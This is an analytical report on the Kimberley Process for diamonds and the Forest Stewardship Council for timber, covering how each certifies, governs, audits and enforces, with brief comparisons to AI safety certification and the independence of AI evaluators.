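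The exporter takes the stones to a government office, where officials weigh and value them. The stones go into a tamper-resistant container with a Kimberley certificate, which carries a unique number, the country of origin, the exporter and importer, the weight in carats, the value in dollars and an expiry date. The certificate covers the whole shipment rather than any single stone. Each government designs its own version, and some divide the work of issuing it. Exporters in the United States get theirs from a licensee, and the Census Bureau validates it, according to *Kimberley Process Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2023).

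If the parcel goes to Britain, the importer declares it to customs, following the government guidance *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*. Customs officers may open the container, sometimes with expert valuers present. If the seals are broken or the certificate does not clearly match the consignment, the stones are liable to seizure. If everything is in order, the officers release the stones, and the Government Diamond Office sends a formal confirmation to the exporting country. Officials in Freetown can then compare what left with what arrived and spot a stolen certificate or a parcel whose weight increased in transit.

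Most of this still happens on paper. The United Arab Emirates issued its first digital certificate, with a code that customs officers can scan, in November 2026, but the paper certificate remains compulsory and a wider pilot will run in 2027, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026).

A dealer in Britain can mix the Sierra Leonean stones with stones from other countries and export them under a "mixed origin" certificate. Trading hubs can issue such certificates without limit and need not name the countries, according to *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today’s mineral governance challenges*, which the Belgian research group IPIS wrote with the civil society coalition and two other organisations. The record of origin then ends, even though every certificate was valid. Official controls end once a stone is cut. The trade then relies on its own system of warranties,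 in which each seller promises on the invoice that the goods are free of conflict diamonds. Under the core document, independent auditors were expected to verify this system, but IPIS says that the scheme does not oblige companies to undergo independent audits or publish results.

The Kimberley Process is weakest at its first step, establishing where a stone was mined. Officials in Freetown cannot tell which river bed a stone came from, so they have to trust the dealer's papers. If a smuggler carries stones across the border from a war zone and sells them to a licensed dealer, the government will issue a genuine certificate with the wrong country on it.

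### The ban on outsiders

Every participant promises not to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Joining is voluntary, but the AWDC, the Antwerp diamond trade's organisation, explains in *The Kimberley Process* that members must write the minimum requirements into national law. The Kimberley Process binds companies through each member's customs law, rather than by contract as ICANN does.

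The ban turns access to the diamond market into a chokepoint. India cuts and polishes over 90% of the world's diamonds, according to Indian government figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026). A producer outside the scheme can't lawfully sell to Indian factories, or to dealers in Antwerp and Dubai. Binzel and her co-authors count 14 African countries that took part from the start, including all the major exporters. No single party controls the chokepoint, and it depends on members' willingness to enforce the ban.

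World Trade Organization (WTO) rules were an obstacle to the scheme's ban on trade with countries outside it. A WTO member normally may not ban a product from one member while admitting the same product from another, and it may set import or export bans only on limited grounds. A country left out of the scheme could therefore have brought a case against those that refused its diamonds. Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, among others, asked for a waiver, a formal permission to depart from the rules. The WTO's General Council granted it in May 2003 and backdated it to 1 January. The first waiver ran to the end of 2006, and members have renewed it several times.

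Some trade lawyers thought the waiver was unnecessary because existing exceptions for public morals and security might have covered the ban. The governments preferred the certainty of a waiver to the risk of a lawsuit. The waiver covers only the ban on trade with non-participants, so it does not protect a member that refuses certified diamonds from another member. Proposals to certify countries for AI safety would also combine a national certificate with a ban on trade with non-participants.

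### Governments decide and the others attend

The Kimberley Process has 60 participants, all of them governments except the European Union, which represents its 27 member states. Together they cover 86 countries. The diamond industry, through the World Diamond Council, and campaign groups, through a civil society coalition, are observers. They speak at the annual plenary, sit on working groups and join visits to check on members, but only governments take part in the final decision. IPIS calls the arrangement "quasi-tripartite". It barely qualifies as a multi-stakeholder regime under Raymond and DeNardis's test, which requires outsiders to hold some authority.

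The observers do have influence. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition reported in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that its phrase "systematic or widespread violence" had come close to acceptance after more than eight years of advocacy, and that a World Diamond Council official had chaired the subgroup that negotiated it. But observers can only persuade, and an agreed phrase has no effect until every government accepts the text around it.

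Participants choose a new chair each year, also by consensus. The permanent secretariat is recent, and its functions are purely administrative, according to the Kimberley Process's *KP Secretariat* page. Committees of members do much of the detailed work. Russia has chaired the committee on rules and procedures since 2007, and China is now vice-chair, according to the Kimberley Process's *Working Groups*.

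The scheme has no complaint procedure for people it harms. Under the core document, only a participant can report another participant's failure to comply to the chair, and everyone involved is to keep the discussion strictly confidential. Review missions need the consent of the country under review, and the regular peer visits that participants added in 2003 are also voluntary. The civil society coalition said in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit, and that many visits had become "tick-box" exercises. Secrecy also covers smaller disputes. At the close of the 2025 plenary, the chair, Bin Sulayem (2025), announced in *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* that a letter in one such dispute would go into the scheme's library but would not be circulated publicly.

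### The arithmetic of consensus

A calculation with made-up probabilities illustrates why a group this large finds it hard to change anything. A proposal passes only if all 60 participants accept it. If each independently had a 2% chance of objecting, the probability of a proposal passing would be 0.98^60, or about 0.30. About 70% of proposals would fail, although each participant would accept 98% of them.

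If each participant had a 1% chance of objecting, 45% of proposals would still fail. For nine in ten to pass, each participant could object to no more than about one proposal in 570. Under a two-thirds majority rule, at least 21 participants would have to object to defeat a proposal, which would almost never happen if each had a 2% chance of objecting. At that same 2% chance, the consensus rule blocks 70% of proposals with the EU holding a single seat, and would block 82% if all 86 governments participated separately.

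Governments line up in blocs, so their objections are not independent. One objection blocks a proposal, so further objections from the same bloc have no effect. If the 60 participants always acted as six blocs of ten, each bloc with a 2% chance of objecting, only 11% of proposals would fail. But 2% is far too low for a proposal that touches a government's army or its main export, and one participant that is certain to object is enough to block it. The calculation also ignores drafting. Before a text reaches the plenary, drafters remove whatever they expect someone to block, so some proposals pass because little is left in them.

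Governments that value the scheme defend its consensus rule. At a Security Council meeting in November 2026, India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, called the Kimberley Process an "instructive example" and argued that resource governance works best when it is voluntary and based on consensus (News India Times, 2026, *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN*). The argument for consensus is serious because the trade ban is only useful if almost every country takes part, and a large producer that kept losing votes could leave and take its customers with it. Consensus makes members willing to stay, but it also makes them very difficult to discipline.

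### Did the scheme reduce the fighting?

The best evidence that the scheme achieved something comes from Binzel, Fehr and Link. They divided Africa into 10,128 squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and recorded whether at least one battle took place in each square each year from 1997 to 2013. They then identified 689 squares where geology and river flow make alluvial diamonds likely. These are stones that rivers have carried away from the rock where they formed, and that individuals can dig by hand and rebels can easily seize. They used geology instead of mining records because war affects where people mine.

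The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in the diamond squares with the change in all the others. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole continent equally and of any permanent differences between squares. Before the scheme, 8.6% of the diamond squares had a battle in an average year. From 2002 to 2005, that share fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the other squares, a reduction of more than half. In the next two periods, the relative reduction was between 6.5 and 7.2 points, partly because fighting increased elsewhere.

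The early reduction may partly reflect the end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone in 2002, which came mainly for military reasons. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, died in battle that February. When the economists left out both countries, the early effect fell by about half and was significant only at the 10% level. The estimates for 2006 to 2013 held up better, at 4.0 and 4.5 points. Comparing squares only with others in the same country and year, which removes the effect of a national peace deal, gave reductions of 4.5 points for 2002 to 2005 and 3.7 for 2006 to 2009. A second database of armed conflict gave similar results. Areas suited to digging for gold, which no certificate covered, showed no such change.

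The study is careful, but some doubts remain. The scheme formally began in 2003, but the economists count 2002 as its first year because officials had asked governments to start issuing certificates at once. They measure every change against 2001 alone, so an unusually violent 2001 in the diamond areas would make the scheme look more effective than it was, although they found no diverging trend before that year. If a UN force deployed particularly to the diamond fields, its effect would also look like that of certificates. The data stop in 2013, before most of the events that people now criticise the scheme for handling badly. Some reduction in violence seems more likely than not, but it would be rash to attribute all of it to certificates.

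It is unclear how a leaky certificate could have reduced fighting. Drawing on a study of Sierra Leone, Binzel and her colleagues suggest that strict enforcement may matter less than it appears to, provided that governments can keep officially traded diamonds from financing rebels, by formal or informal means. Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from about $10 million in 2000 to more than $140 million in 2005, though peace alone would have accounted for much of the increase. The tax on those exports went to a government instead of a militia, which is a gain even where the paperwork is unreliable.

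### What the 99.8% figure counts

Supporters often say that the Kimberley Process covers 99.8% of the diamond business, but news reports differ on what the number measures. Hindustan Times (2025), in *India to take charge of UN-backed Kimberley Process on January 1*, gives it as members' share of world production. Deccan Herald (2025), in *India to Chair Kimberley Process from January 1, 2026*, gives a figure of "over 99 per cent" of trade. The Indian Express (2026), in *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?*, says participants "actively prevent" 99.8% of the worldwide trade, which taken literally would mean that almost no diamonds are traded.

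Production and trade figures differ because trade statistics count a stone each time it crosses a border. Whether it refers to production or trade, the 99.8% figure measures membership. It shows that almost all recorded diamonds come from, or pass between, countries that have joined. It does not show that inspectors checked 99.8% of stones, or that 99.8% are unconnected to violence. Smuggled stones either escape the statistics or are recorded under the member that certified them, in which case they raise the figure. The figure also includes Russian diamonds, which make up about a third of world production.

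Hindustan Times also repeats the scheme's own estimate that conflict diamonds make up less than 0.1% of world production. The figure is low largely because the definition excludes diamonds from mines where police kill trespassers and diamonds that pay for a government's war. A country can also collapse into a war partly funded by diamonds without much effect on the global figure. In 2012, the last year before its embargo, the Central African Republic mined about 370,000 carats, roughly 0.3% of world output.

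### Congo, Marange and the Central African Republic

The scheme's first test went well. In 2004 a review team visited the Republic of Congo (Brazzaville), which was exporting millions of carats a year but had almost no mining industry. Officials there could not explain where the stones came from, and the most likely source was smuggling from the neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo. Canada, then the chair, removed the country from the list of participants in July 2004, which stopped its legal diamond trade. The country was readmitted in 2007 after changing its controls. The evidence was a simple comparison of exports with mining capacity, the country was a minor participant with few allies willing to defend it, and the decision came within weeks of the visit.

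Zimbabwe was a harder case for the Kimberley Process. Prospectors found diamonds in the Marange fields in 2006, and tens of thousands of people went to dig. In late 2008 the army drove them out, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers had killed more than 200 people. A Kimberley review team visited in 2009 and recommended suspension. But the killers were government soldiers, so the stones were not conflict diamonds under the Kimberley definition, and critics had to argue instead that Zimbabwe had failed to control smuggling. Several African governments supported Zimbabwe. In November 2009 the plenary agreed on a work plan and a monitor instead of suspending Zimbabwe.

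Participants then argued for two years over whether Marange diamonds could be exported. In June 2010 Zimbabwean police arrested Farai Maguwu, a local researcher who had documented abuses, after he met the scheme's monitor, and held him for more than a month. In June 2011 the chair, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, declared that exports could go ahead although there was no consensus, and the civil society delegates walked out. A plenary in November approved exports under monitoring, and the monitoring ended a year later. In December 2011 the United States put two of the Marange mining companies on its own sanctions list.

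The definition worked as its drafters intended in the Central African Republic. A rebel coalition, the Séléka, seized the capital in March 2013, and the Kimberley Process suspended the country's diamond exports that May. According to IPIS, the scheme has officially treated only two situations as involving conflict diamonds, this one and Côte d'Ivoire in the 2000s. UN experts estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken 140,000 carats out of the Central African Republic since the ban. IPIS reports that other members stopped only a handful of shipments during the two embargoes, while hundreds of thousands of carats reached world markets.

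Participants later allowed exports from zones they judged free of rebels, and lifted the ban in November 2024 (Kimberley Process, 2024). The civil society coalition concluded that an embargo without strong supporting measures is counterproductive because it increases smuggling and violence. That is a campaigner's judgment from one country, and Binzel and her colleagues' results point the other way on average. Both could be right, because fear of exclusion may give governments a reason to keep their trade orderly in peacetime, while exclusion after a war has begun mostly hurts the diggers who used to sell legally.

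IPIS also reports that the Russian mercenary group Wagner has traded certified diamonds from the same country. Because Wagner's fighters were on the government's side, the definition of conflict diamonds did not cover the stones they traded.

### The founders who left

Global Witness, whose 1998 report had started much of the campaign, left the Kimberley Process in December 2011, a month after the plenary cleared Marange exports. It argued that consumers could no longer learn from the scheme whether their diamonds had financed violence. Partnership Africa Canada, by then renamed IMPACT, left in December 2017, arguing that the certificate gave buyers false confidence. Other groups stayed and tried other forms of pressure. The civil society coalition boycotted the scheme for most of 2016 in protest at the chair, the United Arab Emirates, whose diamond market it considered too lax.

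Certificates remained valid after both organisations left. An observer without a vote can only threaten to leave, and the threat works only if governments or buyers care. The scheme lost two of its best research organisations and some of its reputation, which reduced its input legitimacy without consequences for any participant. African groups now largely lead the coalition. They have more direct knowledge of the mining areas but are also more exposed to their own governments. IPIS reports intimidation of civil society in many member countries and within the Kimberley Process itself.

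### Russia and the G7's import bans

Russia mines more diamonds by volume than any other country, and its federal and regional governments own about two-thirds of Alrosa, which mines nearly all of them. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and Ukraine wanted the Kimberley Process to discuss whether diamond revenue was paying for the war. At a meeting in Botswana that June, Russia and a few other participants, including Belarus and the Central African Republic, kept the subject off the agenda. After the 2025 plenary, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, complained again in its statement *Kimberley Process* (2025) that participants had been unable to discuss what the EU calls "Russia's blood diamonds".

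Russia has an easy defence under the scheme's own terms. It is a government, no rebel movement sells its stones, and its mines are large industrial sites with clear records. Its certificates are probably more accurate than most. Opponents replied that the scheme misleads buyers by calling such stones "conflict-free".

Western governments acted outside the scheme. The United States banned imports of Russian diamonds in March 2022, but Russian stones cut elsewhere, usually in India, could still enter. In December 2023 the G7 agreed on a joint ban, which the EU applied to direct imports from 1 January 2024. From March 2024 the ban also covered Russian stones of one carat or more cut in a third country, and from September those of half a carat or more. These governments did not need the consensus of the scheme's members, and the American market alone accounts for about half of world demand for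 diamond jewellery.

It was hard to prove which polished stones the bans covered. Kimberley certificates cover only rough diamonds and may list the origin as "mixed", so they don't help a customs officer determine whether a polished stone is Russian. The G7 therefore planned its own tracing system, with rough stones passing through Antwerp for checking. The presidents of Angola, Botswana and Namibia protested that it would impose costs and delays on African producers who had done nothing wrong, and the EU postponed the compulsory part more than once. Russian diamonds kept moving legally, with valid Kimberley certificates, between members that had not banned them. The Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry standards body, warns in its guidance on the scheme that trading compliant diamonds may still break sanctions law.

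### Dubai, November 2025

Attempts to widen the definition of conflict diamonds failed in 2019 and 2022, according to *WDC Chief* from IDEX Online, a diamond trade news service. A new attempt looked promising in May 2025, when the African Diamond Producers Association, a group of African governments, proposed its own wording. The World Diamond Council hailed a breakthrough, according to Creamer Media (2025).

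The proposal went to the plenary held in Dubai from 17 to 21 November 2025. *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (JCK, 2025), an article in a jewellery trade magazine, reports that the text would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, organised criminals, private military companies and other non-state groups. The proposal would also have added "systematic or widespread violence" and named mining communities among those the scheme protects. It did not mention governments' own forces.

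The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine refused to accept a text that left out state actors. Many delegates believed the EU was really targeting Russia. African governments said a clause on state actors would infringe their sovereignty, and Feriel Zerouki, president of the World Diamond Council, said treaties never use the term. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS and a member of the civil society coalition, told JCK that the attempt was a lost cause because the EU would never endorse a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

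The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, blamed "a very small minority" and said that 30 countries, including every African one present, had endorsed the change. The minority was six of the 60 participants, but because it included the EU, it represented 32 of the 86 countries. The 30 endorsements came from half of the participants, too few to show that the text would have won a two-thirds majority, though silent participants might have supported it in a vote. The civil society coalition denied that any one group was to blame, saying that vetoes had come from all sides and that many governments wanted violence to count only when someone else committed it.

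The six had a principle on their side, since violence by soldiers harms its victims as much as violence by rebels. But refusing the smaller change left in place the narrower definition, which does not cover mercenaries. Including them might have given Western governments some basis for challenging Wagner's diamonds, although any participant could still have blocked the challenge. The industry's role was also unusual, because in regulatory capture firms normally weaken the rules, but here the trade's own lobby asked for a broader definition and governments stopped it. The lobby's motives were mixed, since wider protection would have helped to sell natural diamonds when demand was falling, and the wording it supported spared the governments that license its suppliers.

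Participants at the same meeting could not agree on who should chair the scheme in 2026. Israel had already blocked Qatar. Zimbabwe volunteered and then withdrew, and South Africa objected to the Emirates chairing for a third year in a row. The United States did not attend, even online. Participants settled on India a few weeks later. JCK noted that Russia and the EU had both chaired the scheme within the previous decade without complaint, but that a bid from either would now be vetoed immediately.

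### New Delhi, December 2026

India hosted the next plenary in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. At the opening session, Ronnie VanderLinden, the new president of the World Diamond Council, asked delegates to settle the definition of conflict diamonds that week instead of beginning "another review and reform cycle", but they did not reach agreement. IDEX Online reported in *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* that VanderLinden did not say who had prevented agreement, and that he would ask Ghana, the chair for 2027, to take the matter up again. According to the civil society coalition, participants also could not agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds and Russia's war. A dispute over how to name natural and synthetic stones also remained unresolved.

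The plenary adopted four decisions, all administrative (Asianet Newsable, 2026, citing an Indian government release). They set up funding for the secretariat from 2027 to 2029, approved its 2027 budget, arranged for continuity when there is no vice-chair, and chose Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. India had hoped for a joint communiqué, but the results appeared in a statement by the chair instead. Before the New Delhi meeting, Zerouki had expected the definition to wait for the next formal review, which begins in 2028.

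## The Forest Stewardship Council and forestry rules without governments

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is a membership body that sets standards for logging and licenses a label for wood and paper. Unlike in the Kimberley Process, where only governments vote, governments have no vote in the FSC. Its founders left them out after watching them fail to agree. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, the United States and European countries wanted a binding convention on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw this as an attempt to control their land, and the summit produced only a non-binding statement of principles. In the same year, Austria passed a law requiring labels on tropical timber but dropped the requirement after Malaysia and Indonesia protested.

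Campaign groups and timber buyers had already begun to discuss a private label, and they founded FSC in Toronto in October 1993. Leaving governments out had a legal advantage because world trade rules bind states. A shop can refuse uncertified timber without breaking those rules, whereas the Kimberley Process needed a waiver for its trade ban. Governments still cannot join FSC, although state-owned forestry companies can. Some governments have funded FSC, and its donors in 2002 included the German and British aid agencies.

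### Six blocks of votes

FSC has more than 1,000 members, who meet every three years in a General Assembly. According to FSC's *Governance*, the environmental, social and economic chambers each hold a third of the votes. Conservation groups sit in the environmental chamber, trade unions and Indigenous organisations in the social chamber, and forest companies and retailers in the economic chamber. Within each chamber, members from the richer North and the poorer South each hold half the votes. Each of these six blocks therefore has a sixth of the total vote, however many members it has.

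A motion needs a majority in every chamber, so members with half of one chamber's votes, or a sixth of the total, can block it even if everyone else supports it. No single member can block a decision the way one government can in the Kimberley Process, but companies can if most of them agree, much like registries and registrars at ICANN.

Companies used this power at the assembly in Bali in October 2022. Campaigners wanted FSC to track the volume of wood passing through the system, which would expose any company that sold more certified wood than it had bought. The motion won 74% of the total vote and 90% of the environmental chamber, but the economic chamber voted 54 to 46 against it, according to *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting in Bali* by Earthsight, a campaign group that investigates illegal logging. The economic chamber also defeated a proposal to bar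 companies from advertising their certificates for handling FSC wood unless they handled some.

Other votes in Bali divided members differently. FSC had refused to certify most plantations that replaced natural forest after 1994, but members moved the cut-off to 2020. This gave Indonesian pulp companies that had cleared huge areas a way to regain certification. Earthsight objected, but 90% of the environmental chamber voted in favour. Supporters hoped that readmission would force the companies to compensate the communities they had harmed.

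In October 2025, members meeting in Panama approved a "roadmap" for volume tracking that the retail group Kingfisher had proposed. *2025 FSC General Assembly in Panama* (Robinson, 2025) gives 2030 as the target date, so a control that most members wanted in 2022 may take eight years to introduce.

### From the forest to the shop

To sell FSC-certified timber, a logging company in the Brazilian Amazon must meet Brazil's version of the FSC standard. The standard has 10 principles, 55 criteria and about 200 indicators, according to Forests, Trees and Agroforestry's *Scientists urge revision of sustainable forest product certification indicators*. The principles cover areas such as workers' rights, Indigenous land and the protection of especially valuable forest. The indicators are the specific things an auditor checks.

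The company then chooses an auditing firm, known as a certification body, and pays its fee. Malets (2009) describes certification bodies as for-profit organisations that are formally independent of both FSC and the forest companies, and that hire experts in forestry, biology, labour law and social issues. The experts read the company's plans, inspect the forest and interview staff and local people. If they find a breach, they issue a "corrective action request" that the company must comply with. A certificate lasts five years, and auditors return every year.

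FSC also needs someone to check the auditors. In 2006 it set up a separate company for this, now called Assurance Services International (ASI). ASI staff assessing a certification body in Australia visited a certified forest in Victoria to check whether the auditors' earlier methods and conclusions had been sound. ASI can suspend a certification body's accreditation, but in 2011 it had only three managers dedicated to FSC, which by then had more than 22,000 certificates.

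After timber leaves the forest, each company that owns it, such as a sawmill or an importer, needs a "chain of custody" certificate until the finished product, such as a table, is labelled. The certificate allows a company to handle FSC wood and make claims about it, but it doesn't mean that everything the company sells is certified. Some sellers encourage buyers to think it does.

Certification is voluntary for loggers in the Amazon. The pressure to take part comes from retailers, which were pressured by campaigners. B&Q, a British home improvement chain, promised in 1991 to buy only from well-managed forests. Home Depot, a much larger American chain, promised in 1999 to favour certified wood after two years of protests at its stores. Large retailers therefore have power over suppliers, but only those who want to sell to them. Most tropical timber goes to buyers in the producing countries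 or in Asia, where few customers ask for certified wood.

### What certification changed

Companies volunteer for certification, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests may only show that better companies apply. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, tried to correct for this in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They matched villages that overlapped four certified logging concessions with villages in uncertified concessions that had similar features, such as slope, poverty and distance to mills. They then compared how much the trends in the two groups changed after certification.

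Between 2000 and 2008, certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%. Respiratory infections fell by 32%. Certification had no significant effect on fires, and the area of gaps inside the forest grew by 4 square kilometres on average. The results are encouraging, but they cover only four companies. Most of these completed certification in 2006 or later, so the study followed them for only about two years afterwards. The pollution data came from the villages' own reports.

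In *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation*, Blackman, Goff and Planter (2015) also matched certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones. They tested for effects at different times and in different subgroups, and could not rule out that certification had no effect on deforestation. They cautioned that certification might still improve forest management in other ways.

The strongest evidence of such an improvement concerns wildlife. Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, placed cameras at 474 points in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, pairing each certified concession with an uncertified one nearby. In nearly 1.3 million photographs, they found mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The ratio was 2.7 for animals over 100 kilograms and 2.5 for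 forest elephants, but there was no difference for animals under 10 kilograms.

The pattern makes sense because logging roads let hunters in, and hunters prefer large animals. Certified companies have to close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers. But the study had no camera data from before certification, so some of the difference may have existed already, and seven pairs is a small sample. The researchers also could not tell which measures had worked.

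Together, the studies suggest that certification changes how companies log more reliably than it prevents deforestation. This is unsurprising, since farmers and ranchers, who do not need logging certificates, clear most of the tropical forest that is lost.

FSC's founders were thinking mainly of tropical forests, but 88% of the forest it certifies is in the northern hemisphere, according to Reuters Events. In Indonesia, certified concessions made up about 4.1% of the logging area in 2008. In Brazil, plantations make up three-quarters of the certified area. Robinson puts the total certified area worldwide at over 160 million hectares. That is about 14% of the 1.15 billion hectares of productive forest he counts, though he gives the share as "no more than 10%".

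Cost explains much of the imbalance, because a voluntary standard tends to attract the firms that can meet it most cheaply. A Swedish forest owner who already obeys strict national laws can get a certificate with few changes, while a company in the Congo Basin may first have to map its forest, hire rangers and settle land disputes.

### The company pays its own auditor

A certification body that fails a client in an audit may lose that client to a competitor. Preferred by Nature, itself a certifier, reported on a debate about this at FSC's 2017 assembly. Speakers said price competition had led to shorter audits, softened findings and efforts to keep clients happy. A study cited in the debate found that audit teams reported fewer breaches when they included someone who had audited the same supplier before.

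PrintWeek's *FSC audit system comes under fire* reported FSC's early defence that certifiers receive their fee whether or not they grant the certificate. This is true of a single audit, but a certifier that refuses a certificate also loses the fees from years of annual visits. Certifiers add that accountants, too, are paid by the companies they examine. That comparison is less reassuring than they intend, since governments regulate accountants partly because of this conflict of interest.

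Critics at the World Rainforest Movement, in *The rot at the core of the FSC apple*, proposed that companies contract with FSC, which would then hire the auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a similar idea on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the change in payment alone mattered, but it is good evidence that auditors' incentives affect their findings. The same problem would arise if AI developers paid the evaluators who test their models.

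Some certifiers objected that central assignment would replace many small risks with one large one, because a corrupt or incompetent assigner could ruin the whole system. FSC's *Can CBs deliver independent audits?* (2017) includes an argument for milder measures, such as a minimum number of auditor days and standard report forms that would help ASI spot trends. According to FSC, the 2017 assembly passed a motion on the integrity of audits with 83% of the vote and at least 65% in every chamber. Earthsight reports that the study FSC then commissioned acknowledged the threat and recommended more research. In 2021 FSC cited higher costs and the fear that few companies would accept a new payment model, and the question remained unresolved.

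FSC has since worked on the rules for auditors rather than their pay. FSC's *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures* (2025) covered a draft with an annex on avoiding conflicts of interest. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a 2025 motion to strengthen auditors' expertise, oversight and accountability, which members did not pass.

Outsiders have exposed several failures. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found certifiers approving products linked to deforestation and to logging in conflict zones. FSC accepted that laboratory tests by World Forest ID had shown false harvest locations for some certified products in Britain. After its certifiers terminated 29 certificates in Ukraine, FSC cited the terminations as a sign that its system worked, and Earthsight replied that outsiders had uncovered the wrongdoing.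 When another critical report appeared in June 2026, FSC (2026) referred it to ASI and said that it could block offenders or cut ties with them. These cases show that audits sometimes fail, but nobody knows how often. Re-auditing a random sample of certificates would be a better guide than either side's examples.

FSC's penalties can also end early. In October 2022, FSC blocked An Viet Phat, a large Vietnamese maker of wood pellets, for false claims. The exclusion was supposed to last three and a half years, but the company was back after 14 months, according to Earthsight.

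### A second label

A company that dislikes FSC's rules can choose another label. American paper companies set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s, and European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. PEFC later became an umbrella for national schemes, including SFI, and covers considerably more forest than FSC does. Many of the schemes that joined it began as "systems-based", meaning they required a company to keep records and review its own objectives but set few minimum standards for what it did in the forest.

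This weakens FSC's main penalty. Eco-Business' *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns* (2020) reports that FSC cut ties with Asia Pulp and Paper in 2007 over evidence of destructive forestry. The company's paper later carried the PEFC label. A paper company dropped by FSC can switch to another tree logo that most shoppers cannot tell from FSC's, whereas an ICANN registry that loses its contract has no other root to move to.

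Competition has also raised standards in some places. SFI began without independent audits, but it added them and put outsiders on its board because campaigners and retailers kept comparing it with FSC. However, each label can lose companies to the other, which limits how strict FSC can become.

### Campaign groups leave

Several environmental groups that had helped build FSC's reputation concluded it was no longer worth defending. FERN, a European forest group, withdrew in 2011, and Greenpeace International ended its membership in 2018. In 2021 Earthsight and 33 other groups published an open letter demanding reform. One signatory was Global Witness, which had already left the Kimberley Process. WWF stayed and told Eco-Business that FSC needed improvement but was the only credible global scheme.

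When a group leaves the FSC, its chamber keeps the same share of the vote, so each remaining member's vote counts for more. Those who remain are likely to be the members most willing to compromise with industry, which may partly explain why the environmental chamber supported readmitting pulp companies. But the chambers also protected critics who stayed. A board member proposed new grounds for expelling members, which Earthsight took to be aimed at the letter's signatories. The motion won 73% support in the economic chamber, and the other two chambers rejected it.

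### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

FSC's troubles are common among similar schemes. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, examined 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). They included FSC, PEFC and SFI, but not ICANN or the Kimberley Process. Each had a governing body drawn from several kinds of stakeholder, transnational standards that affected human rights, and some way of assuring the public that members complied.

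The researchers asked whether each initiative had the features they thought necessary to protect people from corporate abuse, such as adequate monitoring, a usable complaints procedure and openness. They interviewed hundreds of participants but relied mainly on published documents, because they thought a body that offers assurances to the public should publish enough for outsiders to check those assurances.

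Nearly all the governing bodies included both industry and civil society, but only 13% included the people the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine. Most initiatives did not require unannounced audits. Almost a third had no complaints procedure, and only seven of the 27 that had one disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints. Only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effect on affected people in the previous five years.

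MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives had failed as a way of holding companies to account, though they had been useful for learning and building trust. It wanted governments to treat such an initiative as a sign that a law was missing, and not to accept membership as sufficient proof that a company had been careful. It also recommended business models in which workers and affected communities own and run companies, and considered schemes designed by workers, with legally enforceable standards, a better form of private rule-making.

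ISEAL, the umbrella body for sustainability standards, agreed in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* that standards cannot replace public regulation. It complained that the report had overlooked important differences between initiatives, and pointed to a website with more than 700 studies of their effects. Bennett Freeman, who helped found several of these initiatives, argued in *Time to Bury MSIs?*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that they were always meant to supplement governments and that it was too early to give up on them.

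MSI Integrity's review is strongest on how the initiatives are designed. The group acknowledged that it did not have the means to document the effects of all 40, and reading their published rules could not have shown the difference in elephant numbers that cameras found in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. But Freeman concedes the main point by defending the initiatives as a supplement to government, because a supplement works only if the government acts.

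### Governments return

Governments came back into forestry by regulating imports, which they could do without an international convention. In 2008 the United States extended the Lacey Act, an old wildlife law, to timber cut illegally abroad. Lumber Liquidators, an American flooring retailer, agreed in 2015 to pay over $13 million for importing illegally sourced wood, a heavier penalty than losing a certification label. The EU's timber regulation, which applied from 2013, required importers to reduce the risk of illegal wood to "negligible". In 2023 the EU adopted a broader law that also covers products such as cocoa, soya and palm oil. It requires companies to give the coordinates of the land where the goods were produced and to show that the land has not been deforested since 2020.

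Under both EU laws, an importer may use a certificate as evidence but remains responsible if the wood turns out to be illegal. Earthsight had campaigned against giving certificates any formal role, arguing that the schemes' standards were lower than the law's. FSC is seeking more official recognition, and FSC (2025) lists a 2025 motion to pursue it in international regulation as passed.

Some governments of forest countries have adopted the private standard. In September 2018 Gabon announced that from 2020 logging companies would need FSC certification to obtain or keep a concession, according to *Making international standards more credible*. Panama promised at the FSC's 2025 assembly to certify all its state forests. Such decisions could extend certification to tropical companies that would never have sought it voluntarily, but they also make certification depend more on the auditors.

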